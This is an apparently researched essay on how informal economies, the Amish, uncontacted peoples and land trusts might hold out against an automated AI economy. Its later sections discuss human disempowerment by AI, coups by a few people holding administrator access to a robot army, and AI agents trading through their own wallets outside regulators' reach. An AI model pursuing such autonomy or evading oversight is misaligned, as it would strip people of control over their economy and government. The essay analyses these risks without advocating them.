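Economists have disagreed since the 1950s about why informal economies persist. In 1954 W. Arthur Lewis described poor countries as having a traditional sector of small farms and petty trades with more workers than it could use. Modern firms could hire as many of these people as they wanted at a steady wage, a little above what they earned in the traditional sector. As those firms reinvested their profits and hired more people, the surplus of workers would shrink. But an AI economy could grow without hiring anyone,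 in which case growth alone would not reduce the surplus.

John Harris and Michael Todaro asked in 1970 why people kept moving to cities that had too few jobs. Suppose farm work pays $4 a day, a formal job in the city pays $10, and odd jobs there pay $2. If $p$ is the chance of having a formal job, people will keep arriving until the average city income falls to what they could earn on a farm:

$$10p + 2(1-p) = 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

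For each person with a formal job, there are then three doing odd jobs. If the government creates more formal jobs, more migrants come to look for them. If formal jobs disappeared, nobody would have a reason to earn $2 in the city instead of $4 on a farm. Much of the city's informal workforce should then leave, provided the migrants still had farms to return to.

The anthropologist Keith Hart studied migrants from northern Ghana in a poor district of Accra in the 1960s. Many had no formal job and made a living by trading, mending shoes, making clothes, brewing drinks and lending money. People with wage jobs often did the same work because their wages were too low to live on. Hart asked whether this work could by itself raise the incomes of the poor, which is similar to asking whether a separate economy could grow.

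The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto blamed regulation for informality. In the 1980s his team followed every rule to register a small clothing workshop in Lima, which took 289 days. If such obstacles keep capable entrepreneurs out of the formal economy, easier registration should bring them in, and their businesses should grow.

William Maloney, a World Bank economist, argued that many people choose informal work because they like the independence or can earn more that way. He pointed to Mexican surveys in which most people who had left formal jobs for self-employment said they had done so voluntarily. If he is right, people should move between formal and informal work in both directions, and similar workers should be about equally well off in either sector.

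La Porta and Shleifer return to a view closer to Lewis's. In their view, informal firms make cheap, crude goods for poor customers and have badly educated managers who wouldn't know how to run a formal firm. They expect these firms to rarely register, even when registration is free, and to disappear slowly as better firms replace them.

### Productivity and the cost of registering

World Bank surveys support much of what La Porta and Shleifer say about productivity. Informal firms in the surveys had an average of 4 workers, compared with 126 in formal firms. After the cost of materials and energy is subtracted, informal firms produced only 20% as much per worker as formal firms, with a range from 1% in the Democratic Republic of Congo to 70% in Cape Verde. The surveys cover businesses such as furniture workshops but leave out street vendors, who probably produce even less.

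Small size explains only part of informal firms' low productivity. In the median survey, they produced only 21% as much per worker as small formal firms. Workers in the two sectors had similar schooling, but 76% of formal firms had a college-educated manager, compared with 7% of informal ones. The average informal firm had been in business for nearly ten years, and 91% of registered firms had been registered from the start.

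The productivity gap between registered and unregistered firms doesn't show that registering makes a firm more productive, since better firms may be more likely to register. Experiments are more useful. In Sri Lanka, researchers offered to repay firms the direct costs of registering, but this didn't increase registration. When they added a payment worth half a month to one month of the typical firm's profits, about a fifth of firms registered, and about half did when the payment was worth two months' profits.

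In the Brazilian city of Belo Horizonte, researchers offered one group of firms free registration and a year of free accountancy, but this did not increase registration. A visit from a municipal inspector raised the chance of registering by 21 to 27 percentage points. *Informality* (Ulyssea, Bobba and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, describes a similar result from a national programme for Brazil's smallest businesses. Removing the entry costs had no effect, but a later tax cut increased registration by about 11%. The model in *Informality and Entrepreneurship in Brazil* (2026) reproduces this pattern.

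De Soto's explanation therefore seems to fit only a few firms. Registering also changes little for most firms. The Sri Lankan firms that registered were more likely to keep a receipt book, but they did not pay more tax and were no more likely to open a business bank account or apply for a loan. Their average profits rose, but mainly because a few firms grew a lot.

Ulyssea used a model of the Brazilian economy to estimate how many informal firms fit each explanation. Only 9.3% were promising businesses that entry costs kept out of the formal sector. Another 41.9% could have survived as formal firms but made more money by avoiding taxes and rules. The remaining 48.8% were too unproductive to survive formally. These estimates depend on the model and cover one middle-income country, so the last group may well be larger in poorer countries. They still suggest La Porta and Shleifer are too dismissive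 of informal firms in Brazil, many of which could compete with formal ones. But these firms compete partly by not paying tax, which would be a small advantage against a factory that needs almost no workers.

### Do people choose informal work?

Maloney is right that people often move between formal and informal jobs, and that pay in the two overlaps for workers with the same schooling. Flexible hours also matter. In Chile, the share of working women in informal jobs rises by 38% after the birth of a first child, while the share for men doesn't change. *Allocation of Labor in Urban West Africa* (2010), a study of seven capitals, found signs of dynamic entrepreneurship among the self-employed, although less educated workers generally ended up in informal work.

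But many informal employees would take a pay cut to get a formal job. Ulyssea and colleagues report one estimate that they would give up 18.7% of their earnings on average, mostly for stability and better job prospects. *The Informality Trade-Off* (Monnier, 2024) finds that informal work in South African cities is a stepping stone to formal jobs. This fits Harris and Todaro's idea that some people work informally while they wait for something better.

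Even when people freely choose informal work, their choice is weak evidence about a separate economy. Someone who leaves a factory to open a food stall can usually look for another factory job if the stall fails, and may have bought the stove with savings from wages. If formal employers stopped hiring, that person might run the same stall on much worse terms.

Informal work can also help people who never do it. Research on Peru suggests that it limits employers' power over wages, because workers can leave to work for themselves if formal pay is too low. Restrepo's no-AI zone is supposed to protect workers in the same way. How much this protects workers depends on how good a living they can make after they leave.

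### Spare labour in India

Many people in poor villages could do more work if someone paid them for it. To test this, the economists Emily Breza, Supreet Kaur and Yogita Shamdasani hired about 24% of the labour force in randomly chosen villages in the Indian state of Odisha for month-long jobs at outside worksites, and tracked wages and employment among everyone else.

In busy farming months, wages rose and local employers hired fewer people, as expected when workers are scarce. In quiet months, neither wages nor total employment changed. Other villagers took over the work that the men who had been hired away would have done, so over a quarter of the available labour had been unused.

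Much of this unemployment was hard to see because people without wage work had turned to self-employment. At least 24% of the self-employment among casual labourers in the quiet months existed because they couldn't find a job. A survey would count a man selling vegetables by the road as self-employed, but he might have taken farm work at the going wage if anyone had offered it.

Members of a separate economy would benefit from having time to build houses and look after one another, but they would still need land, tools and customers. People displaced from formal jobs would also add to the number already short of work.

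### Cash transfers in Kenya

A larger experiment in western Kenya tested what happens when customers get more money. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) covers 653 villages with about 300,000 inhabitants. The charity GiveDirectly gave roughly $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households, which it identified by their thatched roofs. In the 12 months when it gave the most, the payments came to more than 15% of local annual output.

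The researchers randomly chose which villages received money and varied how many did in each area, so they could measure the effect on neighbours. Eighteen months after the transfers began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than they otherwise would have, mainly because they earned more in wages. Each dollar of transfers raised local output by about $2.50. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average.

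Local firms managed this without much new investment, probably because they had been short of customers. The average non-farm business had only 1.9 customers an hour. A miller who spends most of the day waiting for customers can serve twice as many without buying another mill. Walker, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Slack and Economic Development*, found that Kenyan firms use more of their capacity when they are larger and have better access to markets. They attribute much of the idle capacity to inputs that firms can't divide. A shop, for example, needs a shopkeeper there all day even if there is only enough work to fill a third of it. They expect smaller gains from transfers in cities, where less capacity is idle.

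An optimist could read the Kenyan results as showing that villagers can supply each other with much more than they do and lack only a way to pay. A local currency might then have some of the same effect, as Sarafu did for a while elsewhere in Kenya. But GiveDirectly brought in shillings from outside, which shopkeepers could use to restock.

If the multiplier were the same for losses, a village that lost $100 of outside income would lose about $250 of output. The true figure could be quite different, because the transfers were one-off payments and the loss of wages would be permanent. In Brazil, a bigger cash-benefit programme also led to more formal jobs, including for people who never received the benefit, so money seems to spread through local economies elsewhere too.

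### Where informal sellers get their customers and stock

La Porta and Shleifer found that only 2% of the informal firms in their data sold to large firms, and concluded that the informal economy is largely disconnected from the formal one. That is true of sales between businesses, but a woman who sells lunches outside an office depends on the office workers' wages even if their employer has never bought anything from her.

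Böhme and Thiele (2011), in *Is the Informal Sector Constrained from the Demand Side?*, used household surveys to study spending in six West African capitals in the early 2000s. Households whose head worked in the formal sector accounted for at least 40% of spending in every category, including informal goods bought from informal sellers. The exact figure is uncertain because the researchers had to guess which goods came from informal producers, but they had better data on where people shopped.

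Richer households do a smaller share of their spending with informal sellers. In research that Ulyssea and colleagues review, the share falls from 55% for the poorest tenth of households to 25% for the richest in Mexico, and from 90% to 70% in Rwanda. But rich households spend so much more overall that they can still spend more with informal sellers than poor households do. If the richest tenth in Mexico spends ten times as much in total as the poorest, it spends about four and a half times as much with informal sellers.

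The sellers depend on formal businesses for stock as well. *Informal-formal Linkages and Informal Enterprise Performance in Urban West Africa* (Böhme and Thiele, 2012) covers 5,785 informal businesses in six cities. Households generally bought over 80% of the businesses' output, and the formal sector bought only about 2% of what the unregistered ones sold. Buying from formal firms was more common than selling to them. For example, about 19% of traders with above-average capital bought from formal industry.

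Only 60 of the 5,785 businesses reported importing anything. That figure understates their reliance on imports, because a trader who buys Chinese sandals from a local wholesaler doesn't count as an importer. Imports made up between 15% and 38% of household spending in the six capitals of the 2011 study, and people bought most of these goods from informal sellers. About 30% of the unregistered businesses in the 2012 study were petty traders, some of whom make nothing themselves.

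Researchers in rich countries changed their minds in a similar way. In 1958 the sociologist Louis Ferman sent students to interview 20 long-term unemployed people in Detroit. Nearly all were doing unrecorded work, mostly legal jobs such as home repairs and gardening. Ferman described this irregular economy as "functionally independent" of the regular one. *Informal economic activity* (Henry and Sills, 2006) recounts how later studies undermined that idea. In Britain, Ray Pahl found that people with formal jobs did most of the informal work, because they had the skills and could afford the tools. Households where no one had a formal job often had little informal work either.

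Families also combine several kinds of income. Hart's *Introduction*, an essay on what he calls the human economy, describes a composite character named Lindiwe, a domestic servant in Durban. She rents her home from the city, travels in informal minibuses and sells cosmetics to her neighbours. Her disabled mother receives a state pension. Lindiwe's cosmetics business is informal, but the household could hardly live on it alone.

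Remittances, the money that migrants send home, also support informal businesses. The economist Dean Yang studied how a sudden shift in exchange rates in 1997 affected Filipino families with relatives working in different countries. Families whose relatives' wages became worth more in pesos worked longer hours in self-employment and were more likely to start businesses that needed equipment.

Public services are harder to replace with informal ones. People in the West African capitals bought nearly all their food informally but got health care and education almost entirely from formal providers. They used both formal and informal providers for electricity, gas and water.

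### What happens in a downturn

Informal work often absorbs people when formal jobs disappear. After Brazil cut its tariffs in the early 1990s, foreign competition hurt some regions much more than others. Where the government enforced labour law weakly, more people took informal jobs and unemployment didn't rise, while more people ended up without work in places with strict enforcement.

Having work didn't necessarily leave people better off. In a later model of the Brazilian economy by Rafael Dix-Carneiro and colleagues, stricter enforcement makes people better off overall, even with more unemployment. Informal firms can employ many people while producing little, and they take workers and customers from more productive firms.

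Böhme and Thiele's 2011 results suggest that recessions hurt many informal sellers less than formal ones. As people's incomes fall, they cut back on supermarkets and new cars before they stop buying vegetables in the market. If informal spending falls by 8% when incomes fall by 10%, a stallholder might get through an ordinary recession fairly well. But this is weak evidence of what would happen if most formal wages disappeared. Argentina's odd-job workers lost their customers quickly during the bank freeze of 2001.

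Informal sellers' earnings depend on the number of sellers as well as the number of customers. When Venezuelan refugees arrived in Colombia, informal wages fell sharply, while informal employment fell only a little. People can start selling on the street without an employer's permission, so newcomers can always join, but they take some of the existing sellers' trade.

Between 1990 and 2012, Peru's output per person roughly doubled and formal wages rose, but the incomes of the self-employed stagnated. Informal sellers may have gained little from formal workers' spending. But the labour force also nearly doubled, and informal work absorbed many of the new workers, so any extra spending was spread across many more sellers.

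### If formal wages disappeared

Suppose 100 stallholders take $1,000 a day between them, $450 of it from people with formal jobs. If AI replaces those workers and 50 of them open stalls, 150 stallholders will share the remaining $550, or $3.67 each instead of $10. They will then spend less at one another's stalls, so their takings will fall further.

Petty traders would have trouble restocking, because wholesalers want official money, and would probably have to find other work. People who cook, mend clothes or build with local materials could continue for longer. Informal employees of formal firms would lose their jobs if their employers automated or closed. Domestic servants might keep theirs if the owners of AI still wanted human help, but their income would then depend on the AI economy.

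Poor countries could lose remittances before they lose many of their own formal jobs. If rich countries automate first, a Filipino nurse in London or a Kenyan driver in Dubai might have nothing to send home. An informal shop in Manila could then lose customers even if AI had replaced no one in the neighbourhood. Taxes on wages would bring in nothing, but governments could keep clinics and schools open by taxing the AI economy, though only if enough of it was within their reach.

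The most hopeful point is that a separate economy could have better managers than today's informal firms. La Porta and Shleifer attribute those firms' low productivity to a lack of educated managers, who are scarce there largely because they have better options in the formal sector. In research they cite, an extra year of schooling has a return of nearly 30% for a manager, compared with 6% or 7% for a worker. If AI displaced engineers, accountants and factory managers, some would run workshops in the separate economy, which could make that economy much more productive than today's informal one. They would still need machines and materials, though, and part of their value as managers may come from working in firms that have both.

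Farmers who own their land would probably lose the least, as Russian families with household plots did in the 1990s. But few such farmers live by farming alone. In the Kenyan study area, 98% of households farmed when the experiment began. By the end, 46% of households in the villages that received no transfers also did wage work, and 49% were self-employed.

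## How groups keep a boundary against a richer economy

A group with its own land and a little outside income can still lose both to a richer economy. Its young people may leave, its landowners may sell, and its members may stop buying from one another. Some groups try to prevent this with rules they enforce on themselves, and others rely on a government to protect them. Governments can also restrict the richer economy directly, for example with tariffs. The Old Order Amish, the best-known group with strict rules of its own, also need a good deal of help from the government.

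### How the Amish decide what to allow

The Amish are a Christian group with roots in Switzerland and Alsace, best known for travelling by horse and buggy. About 421,200 of them lived in North America in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*. They live among other people in 33 American states and three Canadian provinces, so no physical border separates them from the main economy.

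Each Amish congregation, or church district, has 20 to 40 households and its own mostly unwritten rules. Elizabethtown College's *Regulations* lists some common ones, which forbid members to own cars, take electricity from public power lines or attend high school. Members review the rules twice a year, before communion, according to the historian Steven Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015). Every baptised man and woman has a vote, and a bishop can delay a change but can't decide alone. These meetings mostly reaffirm old rules. Members usually judge a new device between meetings, when somebody starts using it and the neighbours talk about it. After months or years, the church either gets used to the device or asks the person to give it up.

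The Amish judge a technology mainly by what it does to the community. Families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s and disconnected them in 1910, after gossip on the lines caused quarrels. Later they put up shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes. Many Amish also hire drivers but won't own cars, because people who have to ask for a lift stay dependent on others.

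Mobile phones have been harder to deal with. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes a settlement where about 100 building crews left for work every day and needed to make calls. Someone there built a phone that connects an old-fashioned handset to the mobile network and runs off a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It can't send texts or go online, and it's too bulky to carry in private. Ministers hoped it would replace mobile phones, but Ems often met people who owned one although their church forbade it.

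None of these rules requires members to buy from other Amish. Members readily buy gas grills, shop tools and some farm equipment from outsiders, according to Elizabethtown College's *Technology*. The rule against cars may protect local shops more than a boycott would. At eight miles an hour, a shop 20 miles away is a five-hour round trip by buggy, so a nearby shop can charge more and still keep its customers. The rule works without anyone checking what people buy, but its effect is weaker when members hire drivers.

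### Why most of the children stay

In an interview with Yu (2026) in *Q&A*, the Penn State researcher Cory Anderson says that the average Amish woman has 6.1 children and that about 85% of people born Amish remain Amish. At that birth rate, the Amish could lose nearly two-thirds of their children without shrinking. Their growth is therefore weak evidence that their rules work, and their retention rate is much better evidence.

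Hardly anyone joins the Amish from outside. Anderson's team found only 154 converts over the past 70 or 80 years. People displaced by AI would be more like those converts than like Amish children, since they would be giving up things they had grown up with. But people with nothing to sell to the AI economy would also have less reason to leave than Amish teenagers, who can get jobs in town.

Amish people who leave after baptism may face shunning, which Ems says can be devastating. They may also lose their community's help with medical bills. For *Sharing the Load*, Rohrer and Dundes (2016) interviewed 11 Amish adults in Lancaster County, where most families have no commercial insurance. The church encourages members to give it a tenth of their income, and a deacon uses the money to help people in need. About 30% also belong to Amish Hospital Aid, which pays 80% of major medical bills. In 2015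 it cost $125 a month per adult and covered a couple's children at no extra charge. Its organisers are unpaid, and some hospitals give discounts because the Amish pay promptly and don't sue.

Mutual aid also helps the church enforce its rules. When a teenage boy was hurt riding a snowmobile, which his church forbade, neither the deacon nor Hospital Aid would pay for his treatment.

But mutual aid only spreads the cost of treatment among members, who still have to pay hospitals in dollars. A couple contributed $3,000 a year, and most of that would eventually leave the community, so someone had to earn as much by selling to outsiders.

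Keeping problems inside the community can also protect abusers, so members whose leaders fail them need outside police and courts. ABC News' *As multiple sex abuse cases hit Amish country, women urge leaders* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a November meeting in Ohio at which more than 100 Amish discussed sexual abuse and domestic violence. One Amish woman said that victims who speak out often suffer more at the hands of church leaders. In September, sheriff's officers had arrested a bishop for allegedly failing to report suspected abuse.

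### From farms to furniture

Until the 1960s, most Amish families lived by farming. *Occupational Differentiation and Change in an Ohio Amish Settlement* (1984) found that only 31% of 891 working household heads in one settlement were farmers in 1982, though that was an unusually low share for the time. In some communities, fewer than 10% of households now get their main income from farming, according to Elizabethtown College's *Occupations*. In McDowell News' *Beyond the Barn*, Nolt says that farmers are still the majority in a few small settlements but "very much in the minority" in the larger ones.

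The price of land is the main reason young Amish leave farming. A farm that supports one family can't support the families of six children, and neighbouring farms sell at prices set by outsiders. "There just isn't enough farm land to go around," a garage builder in Illinois, one of eight children, said in the Los Angeles Times' *High Cost and Shortage of Land Pushes Young Amish Off Farms*. Some families move to places where land is cheaper, which is one reason the Amish founded 43 new settlements in the year to June 2026.

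The land shortage seems to be mostly local. By a rough calculation, 60 acres for each of the roughly 80,000 Amish households would come to 4.8 million acres, or about half a per cent of American farmland. But the Amish population doubles about every 20 years, so if everyone farmed, they would have to buy another 4.8 million acres by the mid-2040s. That would be expensive at today's prices, and much more expensive if AI companies wanted the same land.

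Many Amish who gave up farming now sell to outsiders. They run hundreds of small shops that make furniture, garden sheds and quilts, and the largest have sales of more than $5 million a year. Building crews travel long distances to work for non-Amish customers. In some settlements most of the men work in factories owned by outsiders, such as the recreational vehicle plants in northern Indiana. No census measures how much Amish income comes from outsiders, but in these settlements it must be a large share.

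This trade has paid well. Holmes County, Ohio, is home to one of the largest Amish settlements. Between 2005 and 2019, the average household income of 27-year-olds from poorer homes there rose by 24%, the biggest relative gain in any American county, according to Religion Watch's *Amish work ethic driving upward mobility?*. Researchers and local business leaders credit small businesses for much of the increase. The figure includes people who aren't Amish.

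The Amish are a good example of a group that trades selectively, but they aren't evidence that a group can live without outside customers. If customers lost their wages to AI, Amish furniture makers would lose most of their sales, even if no robot could make a better table. They would still have farms, paid-off workshops and long practice at helping one another, which is more than most people would start with.

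### The exemptions that the Amish need

The Amish also need exemptions from some laws. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16, but three families refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, after eighth grade. The case went to the U.S. Supreme Court, which ruled in 1972 that the law violated the families' religious freedom, according to the University of South Carolina's summary of *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. The ruling lets Amish teenagers learn a trade at home instead of going to high school. It may also help keep them Amish, partly because people with eight years of schooling have fewer options outside the community.

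Since 1965, self-employed Amish people have been able to opt out of Social Security, the federal pension system, if they give up its benefits. An Amish employer argued that he shouldn't have to pay Social Security tax for his Amish workers either. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that people who choose to go into business must follow the same laws as others in that business. Congress overrode much of that ruling in 1988 by exempting Amish people who work for Amish employers. The Amish still pay income, property and sales taxes.

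A new group would have trouble getting the same treatment. To qualify for the Social Security exemption, a sect must have existed since the end of 1950 and look after its own dependants. In *Yoder*, the Supreme Court also distinguished the Amish from people like Henry David Thoreau, who withdrew from society for philosophical reasons. People who formed a village after losing their jobs would have an even weaker case, unless Congress wrote new exemptions for them.

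### Peoples who refuse contact

Some groups live almost entirely without outside trade. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 groups in 10 countries, 124 of them in Brazil, that avoid all lasting contact with outsiders. They know other people exist, and many keep away because of past invasions. The count is uncertain because these groups are in hiding, and Survival International campaigns for them, but no fuller survey exists.

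Their forests supply food, shelter and medicine, so they don't need outside money. They are in danger because other people want the forests. According to the report, logging threatens nearly 65% of the groups, mining more than 40%, and drug gangs more than 30%. More than 90 groups could disappear within ten years if this continues.

Contact alone can be deadly because these peoples have no immunity to common diseases. In the Brazilian Amazon, disease typically kills more than 80% of newly contacted people. Members of a separate economy wouldn't face that risk, but they could still lose their land.

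International law bans all outside activity on these peoples' land, since they can't consent to it without contact. The report calls such laws "worthless without enforcement". On the Indonesian island of Halmahera, companies are mining nickel in the forest where about 500 uncontacted Hongana Manyawa live. The companies had known about them for at least a dozen years. One major partner withdrew from the project after a public campaign, which suggests buyers and investors can sometimes enforce a boundary when a government won't.

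The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, come closest to defending a boundary themselves. In 2018 they killed an American missionary who tried to contact them, according to Latin America Bureau's *Profit-seeking threatens to wipe out the world's last uncontacted tribes*. But India also forbids boats to approach the island, and nobody has found anything there valuable enough to fight over. On Great Nicobar, in the same chain of islands, the Indian government plans a huge industrial port that could wipe out the mostly uncontacted Shompen. The government probably treats the two islands differently because it has no use for North Sentinel.

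Groups that have stayed apart without outside help are hard to find. Japan did so for two centuries, but it was a country with its own army, and foreign warships ended its isolation. Small groups have mostly done it on land that was hard to reach or nobody else wanted. Cheap robots would make remote land easier to reach, and an AI economy might find uses for land that is worthless today.

### Sealing off AI markets

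A government could try to isolate the machines instead of the people. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, discuss how to do this for markets in which AI agents trade with one another, which they call a "sandbox economy". Its permeability is how much it and the rest of the economy affect each other.

One reason to seal off an economy is to contain financial crashes. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped make American share prices plunge within minutes, and a crash among AI agents could spread just as fast. Tomašev and colleagues think the biggest danger of an open market may be that agents take people's jobs and worsen inequality.

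One proposal is to give AI agents their own currency and supervise its exchange for ordinary money. Regulators could also register agents and ban trade with unregistered ones. To stop bots from claiming payments meant for people, account holders could be required to prove that they are unique humans, for example with an iris scan or by having people who are already verified vouch for them.

A complete seal would make the agents useless to anyone outside it. A partial seal needs many people to cooperate. If one bakery uses an AI agent to get its flour 5% cheaper, its rivals have to do the same or lose customers, even if all of them would prefer a market without agents. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect a largely open market unless governments step in. People outside the seal would then give up some cheap goods and services, including ones they couldn't make themselves.

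Proof of personhood also gives human work only limited protection, because it shows that a human holds the account but not that the human did the job. A translator could pass the iris scan and then sell translations written by an AI. It is easier to check who did the work in a village, where neighbours can see who bakes the bread.

The rules would also fail if agents could trade outside the regulated system. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes such trade. AI agents would own digital wallets, build up reputations and buy their own computing power and electricity, without a bank account or government identity papers. A regulator who worked through banks would miss these payments, but could still find the data centres because they need land, buildings and a lot of power.

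A separate economy might do better to adapt these tools for its own money. Tomašev and colleagues describe a cryptographic method that lets people prove they live in a particular community without revealing who they are. Combined with proof of personhood, it could have stopped people in Argentina's barter clubs from registering several times to collect free notes. But restricting trade, however strictly, would not stop the owners of an AI economy from outbidding the villagers for farmland.

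### Work reserved for people

Governments could also reserve certain jobs for humans. There are precedents, although most had other purposes. In 1949 New Jersey banned drivers from pumping their own petrol, which kept attendants in work. In 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, to protect patients, while letting licensed therapists use it for paperwork.

The state enforces such rules with inspections and fines, and customers pay for them through higher prices. If a human carer costs $30 an hour and a robot $3, a family that needs 20 hours a week pays an extra $28,080 a year. Most families would notice that, though very rich ones hardly would. People could avoid the law by travelling elsewhere for treatment, or by paying a human to approve whatever the AI decided. Voters might also tire of the law. In 2023, Oregon dropped a petrol rule like New Jersey's after 72 years.

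People who did reserved jobs for rich customers would be part of the AI economy, but their wages could still pay for a village's medicine and spare parts.

### Land that nobody can sell

A community land trust is probably the most practical of these ideas for a small group. A non-profit organisation buys land and keeps it permanently. Residents lease plots, usually for 99 years, and own the houses on them. They can sell their houses only at a limited price, so the next family can afford to buy.

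Members give up the chance to get rich from rising land prices. In the earlier example, an acre that yielded one unit of food a year came to be worth 150 units. If the members could vote to close the trust and share the proceeds, each would have to keep turning down 150 years' worth of harvests. The founders can remove that temptation by writing into the charter that the land must go to another trust if theirs closes. Courts would have to uphold that clause, and the trust would have to buy its land before the price rose, avoid mortgages, and keep up with property taxes.

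A legislature can undo even a well-designed ban on sales. In 1887 the US Congress passed the Dawes Act, which divided much of the land that Native American tribes held in common into individual plots. The government sold land it deemed surplus, and many owners later sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. Native Americans held about 138 million acres when the act passed and 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy.

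Mexico's experience was less drastic. After the revolution of 1910–20, the government gave villages land that their members could farm but not sell, and this land eventually covered about half the country. The government lifted the ban on sales in 1992, but most villages kept their land in common and only a small share of it became fully private in the following decades, though few of those villagers had offers worth 150 harvests.

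### Tariffs and bans on AI goods

A tariff on AI-made goods would help only producers whose neighbours have some outside money, because people with none can't buy those goods anyway, as explained in the trade-balance argument. Where some people have pensions or wages, a tariff could keep a local shoemaker in business, but it would have to be very high. If he charges $40 for shoes that a factory sells for $4, the tariff has to be 900% to raise the factory's price to his. If the factory's price falls to 40 cents, the tariff has to be 9,900%.

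Customers pay for protection against AI-made goods, since they could otherwise buy ten pairs of shoes for the price of one. Smuggling would be very profitable, and software could be smuggled without the tunnels that Gaza's smugglers needed. Customs officers would also have to decide what counts as an AI product. A hand-kneaded loaf, for example, could be made with flour from a robotic mill and a recipe from a chatbot.

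An outright ban raises the same problems and also cuts people off from goods they can't make, such as antibiotics and solar panels. Governments could exempt these, but manufacturers of other goods would then lobby for exemptions too. A village has no customs officers, so it would have to rely on persuasion and social pressure, as the Amish do.

Limits on the AI economy's use of land and electricity would be easier to enforce, because a large data centre is hard to hide. Noah Smith's suggested cap on data centres' energy use would also help people with no outside money, who need affordable power more than they need protection from cheap goods. But the cap would slow growth and reduce tax revenue. If only one country adopted it, companies could build in another, and a government that relied on them for most of its taxes might not want to lose them.

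## What a separate economy would do for human power

Most protections a village might want, such as a cap on data centres' electricity use, depend on a government that cares what the villagers think. It might stop caring once it no longer needed them as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. People in a separate economy could then have plenty to eat but no say in the laws they lived under.

### Why governments and companies serve people now

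*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy, the state and culture serve most people fairly well today, but that nothing guarantees this will continue. People keep these institutions serving them partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the institutions can't run without them. A café sells coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour.

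Governments also need people. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. It needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it. Officials and judges can soften a cruel law when they apply it.

If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, those reasons disappear, even if nobody plans it. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI does better will lose business to its rivals, and a country with a human army may lose wars. People may still have votes, but those votes may achieve less. Strikes no longer hurt anyone, surveillance makes it easier to break up protests, and ministers who rely on AI to draft and interpret laws may not understand them well enough to change course. Companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and winning over the public.

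Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on dividends or benefits but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs, either because AI outbids them for land and energy or because firms stop making things for customers who have so little money. A separate economy would help if firms stopped serving the poor, since its farmers and bakers would still produce bread after supermarkets stopped selling it. It wouldn't stop AI from outbidding its farmers for land, and it would do little about relative disempowerment.

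### Do people lose power when nobody needs them?

Countries that depend on oil revenue, which economists call rentier states, offer some evidence. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show what can happen when a government doesn't depend on taxing its people. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI models, goes further and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are prosperous by world standards. But Saudis have never elected a national government, so Saudi Arabia shows that people can live well on a government's money without having much say in how it rules.

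Norway is more encouraging, because it was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has stayed one. But it still taxes its workers heavily and couldn't run without them, so it doesn't show what happens when a government doesn't need its people at all.

Pensioners are a better counterexample. Most have stopped working, yet democracies pay them large sums, largely because they vote. Similarly, the Scottish crofters who won secure tenure in 1886 had little left to offer their landlords, but many of them had just gained the vote. But pensioners also have allies whom the state needs, since their children work and today's workers expect pensions of their own. If nobody worked, pensioners' votes would have to be enough by themselves.

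Kulveit and colleagues point out that no one has ever seen a society whose institutions didn't depend on people, which makes their argument hard to test. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Gradual Disempowerment* reasonably asked for more concrete scenarios and for evidence beyond the example of rentier states. People would probably lose some influence if the state stopped needing them, but it is much less certain that their votes would stop having any effect.

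### What a fallback is worth in a negotiation

A separate economy gives its members something to fall back on, but how much this helps them bargain depends on how much the other side wants a deal. In the standard bargaining model, which the mathematician John Nash devised, each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of whatever the deal adds.

Suppose the AI economy produces 60 units without a group of workers and 100 with them, and the two sides split the gains from a deal evenly. If the workers would have nothing on their own, a deal adds 40 units, and they get 20. If they could produce 10 units in a separate economy, a deal adds only 30, and they get 10 plus 15, or 25. The separate economy raises their pay by 5 units even if nobody moves there, much as the no-AI zone does in Restrepo's proof.

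If AI improves until the AI economy can produce 100 units without the workers, they can no longer gain anything by threatening to leave. They still get the 10 units they make for themselves, which is a lot better than nothing. A separate economy therefore helps workers most in negotiations during the transition, when a group that grows its own food could hold out longer in a strike.

A separate economy would also keep people in practice at running things. Members would hold meetings, settle disputes, train nurses and learn whom to trust, all of which would make it easier to organise a protest or a political party. This could affect whether a loss of power is permanent. By the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), surviving people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. People who still know how to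 feed and govern themselves have a better chance of regaining it.

Knowing how to grow food won't give people influence over a government with an automated army. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that coups are hard today partly because so many soldiers have to go along with them. With a robot army, he said, a few people with administrator access might be enough to carry one out.

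### What people give up by leaving

Leaving the main economy can also weaken people. Those who move to a self-sufficient village stop working for outsiders and buying from them. If the AI economy still needed them, they would lose their leverage unless they left together and set conditions for coming back. Their departure would also give employers another reason to automate their jobs. If the AI economy didn't need their work and they already couldn't afford to buy anything, their departure would have no effect on production or sales.

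Villagers would still have their votes, and might use them more effectively than isolated people would. The Amish won their exemptions through the courts and Congress without much economic power. But politicians can easily forget a group that looks after itself.

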